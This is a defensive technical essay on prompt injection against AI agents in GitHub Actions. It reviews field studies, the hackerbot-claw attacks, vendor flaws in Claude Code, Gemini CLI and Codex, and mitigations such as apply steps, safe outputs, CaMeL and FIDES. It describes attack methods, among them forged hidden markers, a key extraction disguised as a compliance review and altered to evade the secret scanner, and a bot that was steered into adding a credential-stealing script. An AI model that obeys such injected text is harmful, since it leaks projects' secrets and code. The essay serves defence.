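These figures are a minimum for prompt injection on GitHub because the study left out instructions in visible text, code, commit messages and instruction files. It also had only a small sample of comments, since GH Archive held roughly 2% of the issues that the researchers' own collection recorded in August. A maintainer can conclude that hidden attacks are rare across GitHub, but not that they are unlikely in a project with a well-known AI triage agent.

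### Markers that any commenter can forge

Two-thirds of the findings came from projects that use hidden comments to direct their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on an issue, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent with the first claim gets the issue. In another, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which Copilot agent gets the issue. Findings of this kind rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 per million in September.

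Anyone who can comment can post the same marker. Like the file name in Hardy's story, a marker specifies what should happen but doesn't show that its author is allowed to request it. If the project's agent acts on the marker without checking who wrote it, the agent becomes a confused deputy for that person. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in 10 projects that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check, which would be the most useful to forge.

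They didn't examine whether the agents and scripts that read these markers check who posted them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. The closest attempt was an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository. The attacker had included a fake note to the triage classifier, in a made-up format, claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue.

Stripping all HTML comments would block such forgeries but would also break the projects' own coordination. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by members and the project's bots. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label. This advice is sound, but a stranger who steered the example's `triage` agent could still get it to post a marker as `github-actions[bot]`, which would pass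 an author check that trusts the project's bots.

### Replaying the attacks against five models

Nakibly and Babo also tested whether the 43 attacks could work. They gave each attack to five models acting as the targeted agent, with simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and commenting. They recorded the models' tool calls without executing them. They ran each attack twice, once as written and once with HTML comments removed.

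Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the group, fully or partly carried out eight of the 43 (19%). Seven of those eight targeted triage agents. The model followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 to steal secrets. Maintainers often choose a small, fast model for triage because triage runs on every new issue.

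No model complied once the researchers had removed the HTML comments, but the design of the test made this result almost certain. All 43 attacks were in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The researchers also counted an action as compliance only if the same model didn't take it when the hidden text was absent. The result shows that stripping HTML comments works against attackers who hide their text there, but they could switch to visible text.

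The absence of successful attacks on the other four models is encouraging but limited evidence. If the 43 attacks were a random sample of what a model might face, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Each model gave only one response per item, so attacks that needed several steps could not be completed. The system prompts only approximated real ones, and the study didn't test compliance in live workflows, which some other researchers have done.

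Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none to 16. Returning no answer stopped the attack but also left the issue without a label. A stranger may therefore be able to keep an agent from handling an issue without getting it to obey.

### The hackerbot-claw attacks on Datadog

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking automated workflows on GitHub. It described itself as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen and colleagues report that it opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories in four days. Datadog owned two of them, and the attacks on those two had different outcomes.

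The first attack involved no model on Datadog's side. Hackerbot-claw opened a pull request with a shell command in a file name. Datadog's workflow inserted the names of changed files into a script, so the shell ran the command. This ordinary script injection worked on the second attempt, and the attacker pushed a new branch with a harmless commit. Datadog's rules limited the damage to that branch by preventing changes to the main branch and release tags.

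About two hours later, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program, where a workflow used `claude-code-action` to assign new issues to teams. In the first, it told Claude to label every open issue. In the second, it told Claude to add a line to `CODEOWNERS`, the file that lists whom GitHub should ask to review changes to particular code. The user named in the line didn't exist, so the change wouldn't have given the attacker any rights, but it would have put a stranger's text in a file that helps govern the project.

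Claude did neither. It wrote in the run's log that the first issue was an attempt to manipulate it and that it would continue with its actual instructions. Hamsen and colleagues concluded that the workflow "was not vulnerable to prompt injection".

Two refusals by one model, with one prompt, are too little evidence for that conclusion. The attempts were also rather obvious. Both issues contained a statement that they were overriding earlier instructions, which is much easier to recognize than a plausible but harmful request in a bug report.

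The same article contains figures that show why the number of attempts matters. It cites Anthropic's estimate that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 in 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.24% per attempt:

$$1-(1-0.217)^{1/100}\approx 0.0024$$

At that rate, a model would refuse two attempts in a row more than 99% of the time and still be vulnerable. This estimate is rough because it treats attempts as independent, when an attacker can learn from each failure. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the article gives a 58.4% chance that an attack succeeds within 10 attempts.

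Datadog had more reason to trust the limits on the job's authority. Hamsen and colleagues say that even an attacker who got Claude to run code in the job couldn't have reached sensitive secrets, created pull requests or changed the repository's code.

### Whether to rely on the model's resistance

The case for relying on the model to resist malicious instructions is stronger than it was a year ago. Four of five current models resisted every attack that Nakibly and Babo found in use, and Claude refused both attacks attempted at Datadog. A newer model needs no extra configuration, and it may resist visible instructions, pasted logs and hostile comments in code, which the filters let through. Filters also prevent the agent from helping with strangers' reports, since it can't read them.

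Wiz, by contrast, advises maintainers to assume that an attacker who controls the input will succeed. This overstates the risk from any single issue, but it is the better basis for deciding what a job may do, because a stranger can easily open many issues and needs only one to work. The attacks in the replay weren't written for the models that resisted them, and a determined attacker could test different wordings in a private copy of the workflow. In the GitLost demonstration, adding one word made the agent comply with a request it had refused. A maintainer might also switch to a cheaper model later without considering the effect on security.

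Microsoft (2026) offers a workable rule that treats a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has access to secrets, tools that read files, or a way to send data out. Microsoft has also seen hidden injection attempts in public repositories.

The example's `triage` job meets that description, and its token can also rewrite the code. Even a 0.24% chance of failure per issue is too high for this job, because a stranger could open a hundred issues in an afternoon. If the job could only label the issue that started it, the same failure would produce one wrong label, and the maintainer could reasonably rely on the model for the remaining protection.

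## Separating the agent from the power to make changes

A maintainer can get close to that limit by splitting the `triage` job in two. The agent runs in the first job with a read-only token and records its proposed changes as structured data, such as a label name in a fixed field. The second job, the **apply step**, runs no model. It checks the data against fixed rules and makes the changes with its own token. A stranger who steers the agent can influence what it proposes but never gets the token used to make the changes.

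### How the split works

For a new issue in the example repository, the process would go like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue, and GitHub starts the agent's job. Its token can read the code and the issues, and the job has no publishing token or cloud password.
2. The agent reads the issue and the documentation, then returns a proposal with two fields, a label and a short reply. There is no field for an issue number.
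3. The agent's job ends and its token expires.
4. The apply step starts on a fresh runner. It takes the issue number from the event record and compares the label with the maintainer's list.
5. If the label is on the list and the reply meets the rules, the apply step adds both to the issue. Otherwise it changes nothing and the run fails.

OpenAI's issue labeller and Google's old triage example both divided the work roughly this way, but Google's failed because its script used issue numbers from the model without checking them. The workflow should check every value the model supplies against a rule and take everything else from the event record.

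The step that applies the agent's proposal has to run in a separate job because steps in one job share a runner. If a later step in the agent's own job held the writable token, an agent with a shell could replace a program that the step was about to run. The script that applies the proposal also has to read it from an environment variable. Otherwise, a stranger could inject commands into the script through the model's answer.

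This brings the workflow closer to Hardy's remedy, but the apply step's token still carries ambient authority over every issue in the repository. Only the script limits the step to one issue, so reviewers should read the script as carefully as the `permissions` lines.

### What GitHub's safe outputs check

GitHub Agentic Workflows sets up this separation for the maintainer. The maintainer writes a Markdown file with settings at the top and the prompt below, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow with separate jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

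While the agent runs, it can read GitHub through one tool server and queue changes through another, which cannot carry them out. GitHub calls the queued changes **safe outputs**. After the agent exits, fixed rules determine what happens to them:

- The maintainer lists the permitted operations, such as adding a label or opening a pull request. GitHub drops any other kind.
- Each operation has a maximum number per run.
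- A content check can remove unwanted material, such as web addresses, from the text.
- A last check removes secrets.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes another job that scans the proposals for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the apply step runs. GitHub calls this scan "AI-powered" in its overview of the security layers, so a stranger may be able to mislead it in the same way they could mislead the agent. The limits on kind and number don't have this weakness, because they work the same way whatever the text contains.

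GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists dozens of operations, and some of them are much riskier than others.

| Operation | Default maximum per run | What to consider before permitting it |
|---|---|---|
| `add-labels` | 5 calls | Another workflow may treat a label as approval |
| `add-comment` | 1 | A comment can publish anything the agent has read |
| `create-issue` | 1 | GitHub turns this on if the maintainer configures no outputs |
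| `create-pull-request` | 1 | Someone has to review the code |
| `close-pull-request` | 10 | A stranger may get the agent to close other people's work |
| `dispatch-workflow` | 3 | The agent supplies inputs to a workflow that may have more authority |
| `approve-workflow-run` | 1 | It releases a run that was waiting for approval |
| `merge-pull-request` | 1 (experimental) | It changes the project's code once the configured policy checks pass |

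GitHub's documentation says that permitted "safe outputs" may publish text or merge pull requests automatically, and that whether they need review depends on the configuration. The name could mislead a reviewer into assuming that a person approves each change. If a workflow permits `approve-workflow-run`, a steered agent could even release a stranger's pull request that the approval setting was meant to hold.

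The checks also apply to one operation at a time. The agent can make one change depend on another, but if a later change fails, GitHub doesn't undo the earlier ones. A maintainer who writes a custom job to process the agent's answer has to write the rules for that job too.

One optional setting, `steer`, opens a temporary issue during each run and has the agent read comments there that contain the word "steer". On a public repository, this might let a stranger write to the agent mid-run, so the maintainer should find out whose comments the agent accepts before turning it on. The design is still changing, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was a working draft at version 1.29.8 on 1 October, so a reviewer should check the defaults for the version in use.

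### The triage workflow rewritten

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the relevant lines of the example's `triage` job become a file of their own:

```markdown
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]

permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read

engine: claude

safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, documentation, enhancement]
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---

Label issue #${{ github.event.issue.number }}.
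Answer it if the docs do.
```

The `permissions` lines apply to the agent, and the compiler gives write permission only to the job that carries out the outputs. The `allowed` line limits the labels to four. The task is unchanged, but the prompt no longer includes the title and body the stranger wrote, so the agent reads the issue through GitHub's tools.

The maintainer also has to relax two defaults, the role check on the triggering account and the integrity filter's minimum level, for the same reason that the original workflow had an asterisk. At its default level, the filter would remove most strangers' issues. GitHub Next describes integrity filtering and safe outputs as counterparts, since filtering limits what the agent can see and safe outputs limit what it can export. A public triage workflow has to give up most of the filtering, so it depends heavily on safe outputs.

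The rewrite changes the job's inventory as follows:

| Authority in the original job | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| `contents: write` | Gone, and no part of the workflow needs it |
| Shell with open network access | Any shell runs in a container that can reach only approved hosts |
| Model API key | Gone from the agent's container, though the agent can still make model calls |
| `pull-requests: write` | Gone from the agent's job |
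| `issues: write` | Moved to the apply step, for one comment and one labelling call |
| Token left by `actions/checkout` | Read-only at most |
| Shared cache | Unchanged |
| Other repositories | Unchanged, since anyone can read the public ones |

The maintainer should read the compiled workflow to confirm the apply step's permissions. GitHub's comment and label operations also work on pull requests, so that job may receive `pull-requests: write`, which triage doesn't need. The fixed rules would still let the agent use it only for a permitted comment or label.

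A stranger can no longer change the project's code through triage. They can still waste money by opening issues that make the agent do long, pointless work, although according to GitHub's documentation, a daily limit on AI credits can stop the agent from starting. The new file also separates triage from `summon`, so the job that anyone can start no longer gets the permissions that the maintainer wants for coding.

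The same split would suit `summon`, with `create-pull-request` as its permitted output. Its apply step would need write permission for code and pull requests, because it has to push a branch. The agent could no longer push to `main`, which it never needed to do for that task.

### Isolating the agent's job

The split fails if the agent can get a credential some other way, so the agent's job needs isolation as well as a read-only token. A maintainer who writes the two jobs by hand can start with an empty `permissions` setting for the whole file and grant each job only what it uses. Setting `persist-credentials: false` on `actions/checkout` stops the action from leaving a token on the runner. Even with these settings, the agent's program normally holds the API key it uses to call its model.

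GitHub Agentic Workflows places a proxy between the agent and the model. The agent runs in one container and sends its requests to the proxy, which runs in another and adds the model's API key. Similarly, a gateway starts the tool servers and keeps their keys. The agent can therefore use the model and the tools without being able to copy their credentials.

The container still needs compilers and other development tools. Installing a second set would duplicate the runner's setup and require more network access, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's files and covers selected paths with empty directories. GitHub acknowledges that this is a compromise between security and usefulness. A reviewer should check that the covered paths include any credential files created by the maintainer's setup steps.

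Network limits make it harder to send out stolen data. GitHub routes the agent's traffic through a firewall with a list of permitted hosts. The list helps stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server, but it has to include services the agent needs, and several of the attacks described earlier published stolen data on GitHub itself.

Separate jobs should also run on separate, disposable runners. GitHub's hosted runners start each job on a new virtual machine, but a project's own machine may keep files and programs between jobs. If the agent and the apply step share such a machine, a program left behind by the agent could capture the writable token when the apply step receives it. The cache can also carry malicious files between otherwise clean machines, as in the Cline attack, so the apply step and any release workflow should not restore files from it.

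Tool allowlists limit what the agent can do directly. The `triage` agent only needs to read issues and documentation, so the maintainer can remove its Bash tool. An allowlist of command names offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can misuse a permitted command, as the PromptPwnd test showed with a command for editing issues.

The code behind a permitted tool can also change. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI failed to verify that an installed plugin matched the version a user had pinned, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0, but Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot by September. The example has no plugins,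 and a triage agent rarely needs any.

### GitHub's March 2026 roadmap

GitHub Actions could eventually provide some of these protections itself. In March, GitHub (2026) published a security roadmap with target dates for several features that would help a project running an agent.

| Planned feature | Use for an agent | Target, counted from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central rules on who and what can start workflows | Prohibit `pull_request_target` without relying on each workflow file | Preview in 3–6 months, general release at 6 |
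| Scoped secrets | Give a credential only to one workflow, branch or environment | Preview in 3–6 months, general release at 6 |
| Locked dependencies | Fix the exact version of every action, including those that other actions call | Preview in 3–6 months, general release at 6 |
| Firewall for GitHub's hosted runners | Block unapproved hosts from outside the virtual machine | Preview in 6–9 months |

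GitHub now documents the rules on starting workflows, which it calls workflow execution protections. Scoped secrets, locked dependencies and the firewall have target dates, but a target date is weak evidence that a feature is available, so a maintainer should find the setting in their own repository before relying on it. In 2026 GitHub also released two protections that weren't in the roadmap: the read-only cache for untrusted events and the version of `actions/checkout` that refuses code from forks.

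Under the roadmap, write access to a repository would also no longer include the power to manage secrets, so a person or agent that could push code couldn't also replace a credential. Scoped secrets would help less with the triage agent, because its own workflow is the one that legitimately receives the API key.

The planned firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so it should keep working even if untrusted code took full control of it. GitHub says its hosted runners have had no limits on outbound connections. Until that changes, a hand-built workflow needs its own network controls, which usually run on the same machine whose traffic they restrict.

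### An unprotected tool in Claude Code's action

Isolation can fail when it covers only some of the agent's tools. If strangers can start Claude Code's action, the action runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes credentials from the commands' environment. In June 2026 Microsoft reported that the file-reading tool ran outside this sandbox, in the agent's own process, which held the model API key.

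Microsoft tested the gap in a lab workflow that let strangers start the action. Its researchers wrote a prompt that led the agent to read the key with the file tool. They expected Claude to refuse a plain request to print a credential, so they described the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key before printing it. The alteration also got the key past GitHub's secret scanner.

The researchers first asked an AI model to probe the running system without the source code, and it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the gap after giving a model the action's code and directing its analysis. An attacker could do the same because the code is public.

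Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the tool from certain sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft used but leaves the key in the agent's process, where another tool might reach it. GitHub's proxy is the stronger fix because it keeps the key out of the agent's container.

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rewritten triage agent reads untrusted issues but has no secrets, and its changes go through the apply step. Giving the agent a token for a private repository would break the rule, since it could put private text in its reply.

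### Novee's attacks on three vendors

Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, found similar gaps in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Elad Meged of Novee tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). Novee presented the findings at the Black Hat security conference in August.

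Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a hostile issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on Anthropic's runner and expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several fixes, and Meged, who reported the flaws, says he learned from each fix where to look next. He doesn't consider the fixes careless, since each closed the specific flaw he had reported.

One of the flaws was in a list of approved hosts. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* explains that Claude Code's web tool could contact any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and other files. An attacker could get the agent to request files the attacker controlled there, and SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* says the requests could carry the stolen data. GitLab lists Claude Code 2.1.163 as the fixed version. A maintainer who approves a host trusts everyone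 who can publish on it, unless the rule also restricts the path.

Gemini CLI didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Meged had used the settings that Google recommended for workflows with untrusted input, so careful maintainers were exposed too. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the flaw 10, the maximum severity, and says Google changed how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder during unattended runs. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists the fixed versions as 0.39.1 for Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 for its GitHub action. Help Net Security reports that Google has since begun retiring Gemini CLI and has left the plugin flaw unpatched. A project that still runs Gemini CLI in CI should plan to replace it.

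The Codex finding involved a workflow in which several agent passes shared a workspace. Codex loads `AGENTS.md` as an instruction file, and an earlier pass could write to it. A stranger who steered one pass could therefore leave instructions that the next would read as the project's guidance. OpenAI separated the stages in its own workflow and documented the file as untrusted input. According to Underhill, Novee warned that other projects with several passes may still be vulnerable.

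A maintainer can avoid this by starting each pass with a clean copy of the repository, taking instruction files from the default branch, and passing earlier results as data. The apply step should not use the agent's workspace either, because any script in that directory is part of the agent's output, even if its name matches one the maintainer wrote.

Meged argues that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism" and that the flaws lay in how one stage relied on another's decision. A command that only reads a file may be safe to approve, but its result may not be safe to publish. His remedy is to check again at the point of use. An apply step that only confirms an earlier stage's "safe" label would repeat the mistake. Novee has a commercial interest in finding such flaws, but the vendors' fixes and advisories support its main claims, and the remedy follows from the failures.

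### Valid proposals that serve a stranger

The fixed rules can check a proposal's form but not whose interests it serves. Microsoft found an example in a fork of a large documentation project, where an AI bot could search and read files and open pull requests in response to new issues. Someone opened an issue that presented its request as a "diagnostic telemetry" feature. The bot added an invisible image tag to a documentation page and opened a pull request. If someone had merged it, the page would have run a script in visitors' browsers that stole their session credentials.

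Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test attacks. The bot used its tools as intended, so a limit of one pull request per run would have allowed this one. A ban on HTML in documentation might have caught it, but many projects use HTML there for good reasons.

A reviewer can judge how much a valid proposal matters by comparing it with what the stranger could already do. Any account can comment on its own issue or propose code from a fork. When the agent does either for a stranger, it mainly adds the credibility of the project's name, which could still make a fraudulent link or a misleading answer more convincing. Removing web addresses from replies reduces that risk. Adding a label is different because strangers can't do it themselves, and the project may act on the label.

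The maintainer should not let the triage agent add any label that has a security purpose. If the agent could add the label that raises an issue to `approved` in GitHub's integrity filter, a stranger might get it to approve text for another agent. The four labels allowed in the rewritten workflow only describe the issue.

An agent can also leak what it reads through its permitted outputs, as GitLost showed with a comment. Removing secrets from the output helps only if the scanner recognises them, and it may easily miss an altered key, as Microsoft's example shows. The agent may also read private text that isn't a credential and matches none of the scanner's patterns.

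Restricting the agent's proposals further can greatly reduce how much private information they reveal. Four labels, each present or absent, give 16 combinations, or 4 bits of information per issue. A random 40-character secret with 64 possible values per character contains 240 bits, so a steered agent would need 60 issues to reveal it through labels alone, while a single free-text reply could contain the whole secret. If a triage agent must read private files, the maintainer can have it choose a public documentation page from a list instead of writing its own answer.

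### What a human approver can catch

The maintainer can require a person to approve changes, which is most useful for code. In the documentation example, an approver who reads the proposed change could notice the image tag, but would miss it by looking only at the finished page. The approver also needs the raw text of the original issue, because the request behind an innocent-looking change may be in text that GitHub doesn't display.

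Approval before merging comes too late to stop a leak on a public repository. In the Copilot attack, the stolen credentials were in the pull request, so strangers could read them before anyone reviewed it. A maintainer could instead require approval before the apply step runs, but the approver has to read the proposal somewhere, and a public repository's run logs are also public. Limiting the agent's access to secrets and private files protects them more reliably than reviewing its output.

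Running the project's tests before approval can also cause harm. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* says that pull requests from agentic workflows don't start CI by default, so the approver may have no test results. A maintainer can enable CI for them, but because the agent's branch is in the project's own repository, the restrictions on forks don't apply. A test workflow could therefore run the proposed code with secrets that a pull request from a stranger's fork would never receive. Someone should read the code before starting those tests, especially any changes to build scripts and workflow files.

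Fixed rules can reduce what the approver has to examine. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes one setting that limits which branches the agent may target and another that excludes files by pattern. For `summon`, the maintainer could exclude `CLAUDE.md` and the workflow files and keep `main` as the only target. The maintainer could also limit updates to existing pull requests with a certain title prefix and labels, so the agent can't push to every branch under review.

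GitHub placed stricter limits on its own coding agent. When it announced the Copilot coding agent in May 2025, it said the agent could push only to branches it had created and that workflows wouldn't run on its pull requests without a person's approval. The person who requested a pull request also couldn't approve it. That last rule addresses a maintainer repeating a stranger's request and then approving the result without noticing the stranger's part in it. The rule requires a second reviewer, whom the example repository doesn't have.

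People review proposals less carefully when there are too many. GitHub's default limit of one pull request applies to each run, so a stranger who opens a hundred issues could still produce a hundred pull requests if triage is allowed to create them. The maintainer can avoid this by letting only `summon` propose code, since each of its runs begins with a deliberate request.

It makes sense to apply labels automatically and reserve the maintainer's attention for code. A wrong label is easy to see and remove, whereas a maintainer who received a hundred approval requests for labels would learn to approve them without reading. Replies are a harder case because, although they are short and easy to delete, people may follow bad advice from the project's bot before anyone corrects it. A cautious maintainer might therefore automate labels first and replies later.

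## Tying the agent's permissions to the person it serves

An apply step enforces the same limits no matter who wrote the text behind a proposal. The remedy closest to Hardy's is for the agent to act with the authority of the person it serves, so that a stranger couldn't use it to do anything they couldn't do themselves. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized.

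An agent limited to the permissions of the account that triggered it can still use them on an attacker's behalf. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes a flaw in Copilot Chat, GitHub's question-and-answer assistant, which works with the permissions of whoever is asking. An attacker hid instructions in a pull request. When a developer asked about that pull request, the assistant followed the instructions, searched the private repositories the developer could read, and sent out what it found through GitHub's own image proxy.

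### The intersection rule

A stricter rule takes everyone involved into account. The agent may take an action only if the token permits it, the triggering account could take it, and so could every content author whose text the agent has read:

$$A = P_{\text{token}} \cap P_{\text{trigger}} \cap \bigcap_{c \in R} P_c$$

Each $P$ is the set of actions open to one party, and $R$ is the set of authors whose text the agent has read so far. The allowed set $A$ can only shrink as the agent reads more. GitHub has no setting that enforces this rule, but a reviewer can check by hand how far a setup departs from it.

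In the example repository, suppose a stranger has opened an issue and the agent has read it:

| Action | Workflow token | Maintainer | Stranger | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and the issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on an issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close the stranger's own issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close someone else's issue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Label the issue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
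| Push a branch to the repository | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In `triage`, the stranger is both the triggering account and the content author. In `summon`, the maintainer triggers the run, but the rule gives the same result once the agent has read the stranger's issue. The rule removes every dangerous permission in the original workflow. It also removes labelling, which is the main purpose of `triage`, and pushing a branch, which `summon` needs in order to propose a fix. The stranger could propose the same fix from a fork, but the workflow token can't push to forks.

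The rule has odd effects when an agent reads several people's text in one session. A weekly job that had read two strangers' issues could close neither, because neither stranger can close the other's issue. If the job handled each issue in a fresh session, it could close both.

### Granting a narrow right in advance

For `triage`, the maintainer can restore labelling by deciding in advance that the agent may, on anyone's behalf, apply one of the four permitted labels to the issue that started the run. The agent could use this narrow grant whatever it had read, so its allowed actions become the intersection plus the grant.

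Because a visitor who steers the agent can also use its permission, the maintainer should ask whether they would let every visitor do the same thing directly. Letting visitors add `bug` or `question` to their own issues would be harmless, but letting them close any issue they choose, or add a label that another workflow treats as approval, would not be.

The workflow token can express only some of this grant:

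| Limit that the grant needs | Can the workflow token express it? |
|---|---|
| This repository only | Yes |
| Issues but not code | Yes |
| Only until the job ends | Yes |
| This issue only | No, `issues: write` covers every issue |
| Labelling, but not editing or closing | No |
| Only these four labels | No |

The token can't encode the intersection either, because it doesn't record whose text the agent has read. GitHub Apps can obtain a different kind of token, limited to what both the app and a particular user may do. But the user has to authorize the app first, and a stranger who has just opened an issue won't have done so.

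### How a proxy could supply the missing limits

A proxy can hold the broad token and offer the agent something narrower. For `triage`, it would work like this:

1. The workflow starts the proxy outside the agent's container and gives it the token and the issue number from the event record.
2. The agent gets one tool for making changes, which labels the current issue. The tool accepts a label name and has no field for an issue number.
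3. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy compares the name with the maintainer's list and checks that the agent hasn't already used its one call.
4. The proxy sends the request to GitHub with its own token and the recorded issue number.

To the agent, this tool works much like a capability to label one issue. The agent must have no other access to the token, and the proxy's code still has to be correct.

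Safe outputs provide similar limits, but apply them after the agent has finished. A live proxy could also restrict what the agent reads during the run. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway for its agentic workflows, can already run as such a proxy. It intercepts requests from GitHub's command-line program and filters them the same way it filters the agent's tools. Its published policies restrict access by repository and integrity level, not by individual issue. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes a similar need outside CI. The company's internal portal connects agents to 27 tool servers, which all began as read-only. Once staff started asking for tools that could take action, Cloudflare wanted central control over writes.

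To enforce the full intersection rule, a proxy would also have to look up the current role of each author whose text it passed to the agent. GitHub's API provides this role, and `claude-code-action` uses the API for its write-access check. A web page or build log has no account to look up, so the proxy would have to treat its text as a stranger's.

### CaMeL's separation of control from data

The rule is severe because it assumes that everything the agent has read influences everything it does next. A system that tracked influence more precisely could permit more. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does so by deciding what to do before any model has read untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle a triage task as follows:

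1. A privileged model sees only the maintainer's instruction and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The plan is to fetch the new issue, get a label for it and apply that label.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the issue and returns a label.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines those records and allows or denies the call.

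A hostile issue can change which label the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policies exist because a wrong value can still do harm. If the value were a file name or email address, a correct plan could send data to the wrong place.

This design suits `triage` better than `summon`. Labeling takes the same steps for every issue, so the privileged model can plan them without seeing the issue. An agent fixing a crash decides what to try next based on the report, the code and the test results, and some of that text may come from strangers.

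### Information-flow labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels data as an agent works. One label is for integrity, or how far to trust the data, and another is for confidentiality, or who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the more restrictive label.

The simplest integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A finer label lists every user who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data merges their lists. A policy could then apply the intersection rule by allowing only what everyone on the merged list may do.

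FIDES keeps the planning model's context trusted by storing untrusted tool results in variables. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. To learn something about the contents, it can have an isolated model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can allow such answers because they give an attacker little room for influence. The same argument could justify a maintainer's grant for labelling.

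The guarantee covers direct flows of data. An observer may still learn a little from which tools the agent calls. Misleading text can also cause the isolated model to give a wrong answer.

### What these designs cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacks are instructions planted in data the agent reads. The table gives results for GPT-4o. Each completion rate is the unweighted mean of the rates in the four environments. The attack counts exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, the benchmark scored wrongly.

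| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks, but they halved the ordinary agent's completion rate overall and cut it from 93% to 20% in the Slack environment. FIDES recovered some of the loss. Its completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

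GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with variables. But FIDES would still block many of the banking tasks by design, because they tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A maintainer who asks an agent to fix a bug according to a stranger's description is asking for much the same thing. The tests also left out the fixed answer formats, the feature that would help `triage` most.

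*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes CaMeL's original evaluation as showing that it eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Nikolaou and colleagues later gave CaMeL the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. They didn't run the model without CaMeL, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall the defence caused. Their own system and CaMeL both blocked 17 of these legitimate tasks, and in another 22 the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system.

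That system, CaMeLoT, extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a model of its possible steps and checks that model against rules about their order, such as a rule that the agent must request approval before a drastic action. If a plan fails, CaMeLoT returns the failing sequence to the planning model for repair. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had designed the test around rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

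Checking plans in advance would help less with the intersection rule, because the rule depends on who has commented on an issue, which is known only during the run. CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies, but left CaMeL to enforce those that depend on such facts. CaMeL's planning language also limits advance checking, because *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even restricted Python has features that make plans hard to analyse before they run.

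### Meta's Rule of Two

Microsoft's advice against combining untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to change things or communicate externally comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which applies the limit to each session. If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta modeled the rule on a similar one for the Chromium browser.

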